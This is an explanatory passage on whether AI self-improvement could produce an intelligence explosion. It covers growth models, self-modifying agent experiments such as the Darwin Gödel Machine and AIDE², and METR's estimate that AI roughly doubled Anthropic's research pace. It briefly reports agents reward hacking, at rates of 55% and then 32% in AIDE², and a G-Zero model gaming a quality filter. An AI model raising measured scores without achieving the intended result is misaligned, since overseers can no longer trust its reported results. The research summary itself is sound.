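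Ho and Whitfill considered a case between the two, with σ equal to 1. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research input and its supply stops growing, AI labour supplies only the remaining third, so r should be divided by three. Even the estimate for language models, 1.9, falls to about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller correction for the same problem, lowering r from 4 to 3. They argued that companies had never been able to run many more near-frontier experiments, since their largest models grew along with their computing power. Dividing by three instead would have made their final estimate about 0.5.

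Small experiments might be informative enough for AI researchers to keep speeding up progress. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some of its properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If researchers got steadily better at such predictions, they could do more with the same chips.

Progress could also become much faster before a shortage of computing stops it accelerating. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which labour and computing are mildly complementary, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent labour would then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. At that speed, a year's worth of progress at the original pace would take about 12 days.

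### Data and tasks that AI cannot do

Training data may run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress, and people may be unable to demonstrate superhuman skills. As with mathematics and programming, an AI can partly learn AI research from automatic checks instead, because it can change some code and measure whether a small model trains faster. In biology, it might have to wait weeks for a result that is still hard to interpret. A system could therefore become superhuman at AI research well before it becomes superhuman at everything else.

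Even a few tasks that AI can't do might delay the rest, as in the Amdahl's law argument about *AI 2027*. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which progress still explodes if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. That work included AI improving chips as well as software, so it is only indirect evidence about software alone. Nobody has good data on which research tasks AI will take over last.

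### More researchers or better ones

The growth model treats a more efficient AI as a larger workforce. Tadepalli challenged this in October 2026 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic analysis of AI research. Tadepalli points out that, by the model's logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, Ho and Whitfill doubt that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have much impact on the world.

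Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of software progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work each chip does on those tasks. People do the remaining tasks, and every task is essential.

Greater efficiency alone can raise research output only so far, because some tasks still need people. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, even unlimited AI labour raises output only about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90% of them. Greater capability alone is also limited, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. If they provide ten times as much labour as the human staff, total output can't exceed 11 times what the staff could do on their own, however many tasks AI can handle.

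An explosion therefore requires the returns for both efficiency and capability to be above 1. Tadepalli estimated the efficiency return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency on fixed tasks by the growth rate of research staff, and got 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Capability was harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that AI can complete, and estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still have to do. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, the capability return was 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

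| Result | Share of 200,000 simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the inputs are so uncertain. A more informative result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore help forecasters more than better measurements of anything else in the model.

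The capability estimate is high but should be treated with caution. It measures a task's difficulty by its length, although a short task that requires a rare insight can be harder than a long, routine one. METR's tasks also take people at most 16 hours, so applying the trend to research projects that last months is an extrapolation. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even when both returns are above 1.

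In this model, people never become completely unnecessary. Progress can accelerate without full automation, as long as the share of work that only people can do shrinks fast enough. But if people left while even 1% of the tasks were still beyond AI, research would stop. Human help could therefore determine whether progress explodes or stops, even when people do very little of the work.

### How short each round can get

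The remaining obstacle is that training a leading model can take three months or more, which could slow the loop. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could use part of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish each run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model stronger. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their model, their probabilities changed by only a percentage point or two.

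This works only if training runs can keep getting shorter. In the growth model, every small gain improves the AI immediately, but Ord points out that in practice gains arrive in rounds. A finite number of rounds produces only a finite improvement, however large each gain is. Reaching infinity on a definite date, as Solomonoff's equations did, would take infinitely many rounds, so the time per round would have to shrink towards zero.

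The time per round would also have to shrink quickly enough for the total to stay finite. If successive rounds took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, ten rounds would take 2.9 years and a thousand would take 7.5. The total would grow without limit, so infinitely many rounds would never all finish.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those improvements would soon run out unless the model itself improved. Better training methods take months to develop and use, and new ways to manufacture chips can take decades. Ord thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while generation times were shrinking, then settle at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off near some limit.

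Progress can be fast even with a minimum generation time, because each gain could be larger than the last. Suppose every round takes three months and improves software 2-fold, then 4-fold, 16-fold, 256-fold and 65,536-fold. After 15 months, software is about two billion times better.

Governments could also set a minimum time for each round. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Suppose the first round takes 90 days of work, each later round takes 25% less time than the one before, and the wait is added to every round.

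| Rounds finished | No required wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 158 days | 278 days | 338 days |
| 4 | 246 days | 486 days | 606 days |
| 8 | 324 days | 804 days | 1,044 days |
| 12 | 349 days | 1,069 days | 1,429 days |

A 90-day wait would limit the AI to about four rounds a year, however fast it worked, while any number could otherwise fit into 360 days. The rule has the greatest effect later, when the work takes only days and people would otherwise have almost no time to examine one model before the next arrived.

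The wait limits the number of rounds but not how much a model can improve in each one. A company could respond by making larger improvements each time, or many small ones that don't count as "much stronger". Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period, which would address both. An unconstrained AI would have to wait only as long as training and experiments take. To find out how long that is, Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

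## 2025 and 2026: experiments with programs that improve themselves

Growth models estimate what might happen once AI does all the research. Researchers have also tested self-improvement directly, by building small systems that change themselves. Many of these systems get better at their tasks, some over dozens of rounds. There is much less evidence that they get better at improving themselves, as Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires.

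Suppose a program rewrites its own code twice, and its test score rises from 20 to 30 and then to 36. The second gain is smaller, but the easy improvements may have come first, so these task gains don't show whether the program became worse at rewriting itself. To find out, a researcher could give the original program and the 30-point version each a copy of the same code to improve, with the same budget. If the original adds 4 points and the newer version adds 6, the newer version is the better improver. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*.

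*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) surveys self-improvement experiments and sorts them by what improves and what drives the improvement. What improves can be a single answer, the model's weights, the software around the model, the environment it learns in, or the improver itself. The feedback that drives the improvement can come from people, automatic results such as program tests, another AI's judgement, or rules that change as the system learns. An experiment is closer to full autonomy if the improver itself can change and people don't supply the feedback.

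### A coding agent that edits its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a language model that could run commands and edit files. Researchers call the software that turns a model into a working agent its harness, and this agent could rewrite its own. Each round had three steps:

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
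2. The parent studied its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code.
3. The new version took a programming test and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

The researchers kept the language models, the tests and the rule for picking parents fixed, and set the number of rounds at 80. A run on SWE-bench, which tests changes to existing software projects, took about two weeks and raised the share of tasks solved from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

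A human programmer might have made many of the same changes. For example, the agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to try several solutions and choose the best. The changes also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the run. It solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks with the original harness and 59.5% with the final one.

In Liu and colleagues' scheme, automatic tests drove improvements to the harness. The system was autonomous within a run because no person chose the individual changes, but it could not retrain its model or change how the search worked.

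For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits. That version's gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that the self-edited agents had become better editors. This isn't a swap test, because after the first few rounds the two runs were editing different programs. Zhang's team also didn't know whether a longer run would have kept improving. The final agent was behind the best commercial ones.

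### A model that sets its own problems

A system can also improve by changing its model's weights. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model sets itself programming problems and learns from trying to solve them. Each problem is to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The system checks both the problems and the answers by running the code in Python.

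The model earns a reward for each correct answer, and another for setting problems of a useful difficulty. If it solves a problem in a share s of its attempts, the reward for setting that problem is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

The model receives a reward of 0.875 for setting a problem that it solves once in eight attempts, and no reward for one that it always or never solves. As it improves, it therefore has to set harder problems to keep receiving rewards.

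Zhao and colleagues fixed the starting model, the learning algorithm, the types of problem and the checker. The only example they supplied was a program that returns its input. The average score of their main coding model, which has 7 billion weights, rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests. The best comparable model trained on problems selected by people scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the model had practised only on code.

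Here the model's weights and its supply of problems improved together, with feedback from an automatic checker. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, the model had already learned from human writing and code before the experiment, so the "zero" refers only to the later training.

Larger models gained more. A model with 3 billion weights improved by 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion improved by 13.2. On tasks like those they had practised, the smallest model levelled off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

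Later experiments with similar methods differed in how long their gains lasted. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that an earlier method, R-Zero, averaged 49.1 on mathematics tests after three rounds but fell to 42.9 by the fifth. A version designed to keep the problems varied improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6. In *G-Zero* (2026), a third round of training failed because the model had learned to write answers so short that a quality filter rejected all 1,994 new training examples. *J-Zero* (2026), which also trains the AI that judges the answers, improved in all ten rounds.

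Some of the differences may be luck. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes an experiment that ran the same training recipe four times. Only one run clearly improved in all three rounds, while another improved twice and then got worse.

The closest experiment to a simple AI learning entirely alone is *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026). It uses no pretrained model and no human examples. One part of the system searches through possible computer programs for ones that generate useful training data, and a learner trains on that data. With more computing power, the learner got steadily better at predicting several kinds of natural data it had never trained on. Cowsik and colleagues call this an initial proof of concept, and the system is far from superhuman at anything.

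### A research agent that ran for eight days

In September 2026 the company Weco AI published *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tests a system called AIDE². The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model or designing an algorithm. In the outer loop, another agent reads the results and rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best earlier version on data that the research agent can't access.

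AIDE² ran for eight days on its own. It tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, the last of them at step 85, and its score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. That agent also ran the outer loop, so the result relied on those two years of human work and doesn't show that AIDE² did two years of work in eight days.

The rewrites changed the harness. The final agent explored several approaches at once instead of always building on the best one, and it gave its model short summaries instead of the full history of its work. On the outside tests, this made typical prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter, so the same budget could pay for more attempts. Srikanth and colleagues fixed the language models, the tasks, the spending on each task, the selection rule and the agent in the outer loop. Automatic scores drove changes to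 the harness but not to the improver, so AIDE² was autonomous in much the same way as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The number of accepted rewrites is weaker evidence than it seems. Chen and colleagues show that a loop of this kind will accept changes even if none of them helps, because test scores vary by chance. If all versions are equally good, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the best score so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. With 99 rewrites, the expected number of accepted changes is

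1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

Srikanth's team completed three runs, with seven, four and two accepted rewrites, an average of 4.3. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which may not be true for AIDE², but the count alone can't show that the agent improved.

Four outside tests not used for selection are much better evidence. The final agent beat the original on all four and at least matched Weco's own agent. One test involved weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. But the version from step 47 did better than the final agent on two of the four tests, so the second half of the run brought no clear overall gain.

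The final agent was also less prone to reward hacking, or raising a measured score without achieving the intended result. In 38 further tests, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although the system had never selected for a lower rate.

### Improving at improving

Three of the 2026 experiments directly compared an earlier improver with a later one. Srikanth's team had the step-47 version of the research agent run the outer loop and compared it with Weco's agent. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that it could also rewrite the part that proposes changes. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced MetaRSI-v1, which can change its training data, harness and weights, and its policies for choosing among such changes. One model does all the work in MetaRSI-v1, but it does not control a sealed test.

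| Experiment | Measure | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE² | Average final score after 50 steps | 0.782 | 0.780 |
| Hyperagents | Gain on a new task after 50 rounds | 0.0 | 0.62 |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Gain in one round | 4.9 points | 7.2 points |

The AIDE² result is inconclusive. The later improver got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the earlier one after about 40, but each had only three runs, and the results varied too much to show whether the later one was really faster. More runs would have been too expensive.

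The Hyperagents result looks much stronger. The system first practised improving agents that review research papers and design rewards for robots. The researchers then tested its improver on an unfamiliar task, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. They started from the same simple grader each time and kept the improver fixed. The improver it had after this practice produced a grader that scored 0.62, while the original improver typically produced no gain.

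Part of that difference arose because the starting grader scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. In a longer test of 200 rounds, in which the improvers could keep changing, the system scored 0.61 without the earlier practice and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Practice therefore gave the improver a large head start but didn't clearly raise the system's final score.

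MetaRSI-v1 provides the clearest evidence that updating an improver can increase the gains it produces. The original and updated improvers each started from a copy of the same system, with equal budgets. In one round, the updated improver added 2.3 points more than the original, or about 47% more. Over five rounds, it added 26.2 points and the original added 20.7, so its advantage in the other four rounds averaged only about one point. Liu and colleagues also note that the gains shrank for both improvers, and that the equal budgets exclude the resources used to update the improver.

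So a better improver can still make slower progress, as in the growth models when r is below 1. Five rounds are too few to tell whether progress slowed here for the same reason or because the system was nearing the highest score its test allowed.

Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget. The later improver did better in three of them, including MetaRSI-v1, and the fourth had mixed results. Only 20 of the 90 studies independently checked the results of two or more full runs, so little is known about how reliably these gains would recur.

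### Whether self-improvement soon levels off

In November 2025 the management researcher Mohamed El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no AI design had ever shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. He wrote that in every experiment designed to test the idea, performance had improved modestly for one or two cycles and then levelled off.

The claim about one or two cycles was already wrong, because the Darwin Gödel Machine, published that May, was still producing new best versions after round 56. J-Zero has since improved for ten rounds, and AIDE² reached its highest score on its selection tasks at step 85.

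El Louadi's broader claim still holds, mainly because of the word "open-ended". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers. Nearly all the systems it covers improve against a standard they can't change, and people usually check the results. The Hyperagents researchers write that they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

Most of the successes are also in fields where a computer can check the answers. Tan and colleagues counted 55 self-improvement loops in 22 fields. For 53 of the loops, the field's practical work can be checked by running tests or a simulation, or by reproducing a published result.

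El Louadi also argued that people had originated every major advance in AI design, and the experiments since then give little reason to disagree. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), AI agents chose and ran all the experiments after the run started. They found better ways to train models by combining known techniques, but proposed nothing as new as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

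These limits are weaker evidence against a future intelligence explosion than they might seem. Most of the agents that rewrote their own code couldn't retrain the model they depended on, and Ord expects the gains from such rewriting to run out soon. A system that also trained its successors might keep improving. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers left out such training because it takes so much computing power.

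*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the strength of the wider feedback loops from existing data. Its rough calculation suggests that the loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration by themselves but are getting stronger. The companies best able to test this are those with the computing power to retrain leading models, and outsiders see only the results they publish.

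## 2026: measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, the organisation that made the time-horizon measurements, study its internal records. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. People and AI were doing this research together, so the result is evidence about the progress multiplier and labour uplift.

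### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic had already estimated, in a document published in August 2026, that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

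METR's access lasted from 12 August to 29 October. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list, which also includes measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model. The team saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

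METR takes no payment from AI companies and relies on donations, according to Chan and Huamani's 2026 Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. However, Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work. One team member had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's contribution.

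The main weakness is that outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of what might hold research back. METR could still publish its main conclusions and point out where the redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

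### About twice as fast

METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the comparison uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year, a pace of 1.9 would mean that it now rises by 19.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
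|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index before the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval makes the main result look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

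METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do, in which case a comparison that includes those companies could understate its progress.

The unreleased models matter because they show whether the faster pace lasted. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise no change. The newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible. But Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make any normal pace look fast. The best models are also nearing full marks on many of the benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further gains.

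METR based its overall judgement on the hidden evidence as well as the index. Most but not all of the team agreed with the judgement, which applies only to well-specified tasks, where people can state clearly what they want and grade the result.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at that time. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share.

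One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them.

The 80% makes it possible to estimate the progress multiplier, if the different causes simply add up. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2. AI supplied 0.8 of the increase and everything else supplied 0.2, so without AI the pace would be 1.2. The multiplier is then

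2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

With this multiplier, a step that would take people 10 years without AI takes about 6. The same calculation gives a multiplier of about 1.2 if the overall pace is 1.3 instead of 2, and about 2.1 if the pace is 3. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. Even so, it is far below the 5 that *AI 2027* assigned to a superhuman coder.

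Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for a twofold acceleration. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation of research is a plausible cause. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

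### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must speed up the researchers themselves by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), whose 2020 forecast used the brain to estimate compute needs, tried to work out how much more. She was a METR employee but had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts. Her argument has three steps.

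1. **From overall progress to software.** AI improves through more training compute and through better software. Training compute was not growing any faster, so software had to supply all the extra speed. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in total. Doubling the total to four while compute still contributes one means that software has to contribute three. If software had supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress, it would have to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is likewise 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
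2. **From software to labour.** Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that the pace of software progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If experiment compute keeps growing as before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. That means 2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times.
3. **From the first months to today.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose software used to double every year, each doubling took twice as much research as the last, and the company doubled its research effort every year to keep up. If software now doubles every six months, research effort has to double every six months too. Anthropic can't hire that fast, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the labour uplift may need to be about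 10.

Cotra compares a labour uplift of 10 to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speed-up with ten times as many employees, or with any number, because they would get in one another's way.

The second step uses a square because it gives labour and experiments equal weight. If labour has a weight of *a* and experiments have a weight of 1 − *a*, the uplift needed to make software progress *s* times as fast is *s*<sup>1/a</sup>.

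| Weight of labour | Uplift needed for software twice as fast | Uplift needed for software three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 8 | 27 |
| One-half (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Two-thirds | 2.8 | 5.2 |

The top row uses the weights from Ho and Whitfill's calculation in which computing accounts for two-thirds of research input. An uplift of 27 would be hard to believe at a company whose researchers still direct most of the work, so either labour matters more than these weights imply or something else contributed to the acceleration.

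The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If the elasticity were 0.5, with equal weights, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of software progress, so AI help for researchers could not explain a threefold increase. If the elasticity were 2, an uplift of about 3 to 6 would be enough.

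Karthik Tadepalli, whose model separated efficiency from capability, doubts that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments when its researchers become more productive. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from experiment compute. After accounting for the extra experiments, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

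Tadepalli weights labour at 0.55 and experiments at 0.45, using values from a model by Ryan Greenblatt. With these weights, tripling both inputs triples the pace of software progress, so researchers need an uplift of 3 rather than 7.4. Labour then accounts for 55% of the increase. As a rough check, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

Tadepalli's objection is based on Anthropic's incentives, and METR did not verify how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic first agreed to let METR check the split between capabilities and safety, but dropped the plan before METR reached a conclusion. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI caused that part of the acceleration indirectly, which could count as part of its contribution. But an AI with a fixed stock of chips could not run the extra experiments, so Tadepalli's lower share is the better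 guide for that case.

### What researchers report about themselves

Cotra's figure of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls in October, staff voted with emoji and said, on average, that the best internal model sped up their own work about 12-fold. METR considered this very loose evidence. The voters may not be typical, and "faster at my work" could mean many things.

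Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* assesses claims of this kind by labour uplift, a stricter measure that counts meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt, who wrote it, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AIs had achieved even a fourfold uplift. Someone who finishes a week of coding in an afternoon may honestly report a tenfold gain even though their labour uplift is much smaller, because the rest of the job takes as long as before.

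Anthropic also found that each of its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures quantity over quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless used the figure to estimate a labour uplift. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found an uplift of more than 2 in every standard economic model he tried.

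A simple example gives a similar result. Suppose coding has a weight of one-third in research and all other work has two-thirds. Eight times as much code then doubles a researcher's output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. The uplift is smaller if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with him.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust polls.

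METR (2026) made a similar criticism in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report from February. Anthropic had surveyed its staff as part of an argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the company's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

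In February, Anthropic cited staff opinions as evidence that AI could do little research by itself, while the October polls suggest that AI helps enormously. Poor survey methods could distort either result. METR also complained in May that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it completely. Six months later, METR found roughly that happening at Anthropic.

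### How much work people hand over

By Anthropic's own measurements, the share of its research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People were still closely involved in about three-quarters of the work.

This share is too small to explain a labour uplift of 10 by itself. If AI took over 26% of researchers' work and they did the rest at their old speed, they would get only about 1.35 times as much done. To reach 10, they would have to do the remaining 74% about 7.4 times as fast. So if Cotra is right, most of the uplift in August would have had to come from AI helping people with work they still directed. The comparison is rough, because some of what AI now does is work that nobody would have bothered with before.

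In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, working without human help, completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure in March was 23%.

The agents' success rate varied widely by task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and may choose harder ones as they learn what the agents can do. The success rate could then stay flat even while the agents improved.

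An AI with a 46% success rate can be a great help to a researcher who checks its results and still be unable to do the researcher's job. Suppose a project has five steps of this length, and the agent has a 46% chance of completing each one. If a person spots every failure and asks for another attempt, each step takes about 2.2 attempts on average and the project gets finished. If nobody checks and one failure ruins the project, the chance of success is 0.46<sup>5</sup>, or about 2%. With a 79% chance of completing each step, it would be about 31%. This example is simplified, since real agents can catch some of their own mistakes and some tasks may fail however often they try.

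According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found in its interviews that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Researchers did describe "signs of life", early hints that such contributions might come soon. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

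### Work without clear answers

Most of these measurements leave out work that depends on judgement, such as choosing what to research. In its next update on AI abilities, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tested some work of this kind and added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its collection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

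Designing a good test is part of AI research, so the first result is direct evidence of a gap. It doesn't show how wide the gap is, because a design that is almost useful counts the same as a hopeless one. A small improvement could turn many failures into successes.

Even in programming, automatic checks can overstate what AI has achieved. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions by recent AI agents that passed the checks in a version of SWE-bench, a programming test. A researcher who has to repair or discard that much of an agent's work gains less than the benchmark score suggests.

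Researchers can check for acceleration without relying on companies' figures by studying public discoveries, which have dates and which other people can inspect. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. An earlier METR study looked at a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and separated the improvements made by people from those made by AI agents.

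Counts of easily verified discoveries are an imperfect substitute for data from inside a laboratory. The number can rise because more people are looking, or because they spend more on computing. It can also stay flat while companies make rapid progress and keep their methods secret. Even a sharp rise would not show how well AI does at open-ended work.

### Assisted speed and speed alone

The evidence for a substantial speed-up at Anthropic is fairly good, since METR saw data that the company had no obvious reason to invent and several rough methods all indicate that AI helps a lot. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. A progress multiplier of 1.7 is a reasonable central figure for October 2026, but anything from slightly above 1 to a little over 2 fits what METR published. The labour uplift could be 3 or 10, depending on how much experiments matter and how many more of them Anthropic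 ran.

None of these figures measures how fast AI does research alone. At a multiplier of 1.7, taking AI away from Anthropic would reduce its pace by about 40%. Taking the researchers away would probably reduce it far more, and could even stop it completely, because they still do the parts of model training that AI can't manage by itself. To measure the speed of AI alone, someone would have to give an AI a laboratory's computing power, let it choose and run its own research for several months, and compare the results with those of a human team with the same machines. Weco's eight-day experiment did this on a tiny scale, but people had chosen the tasks and the AI could not retrain its own model.

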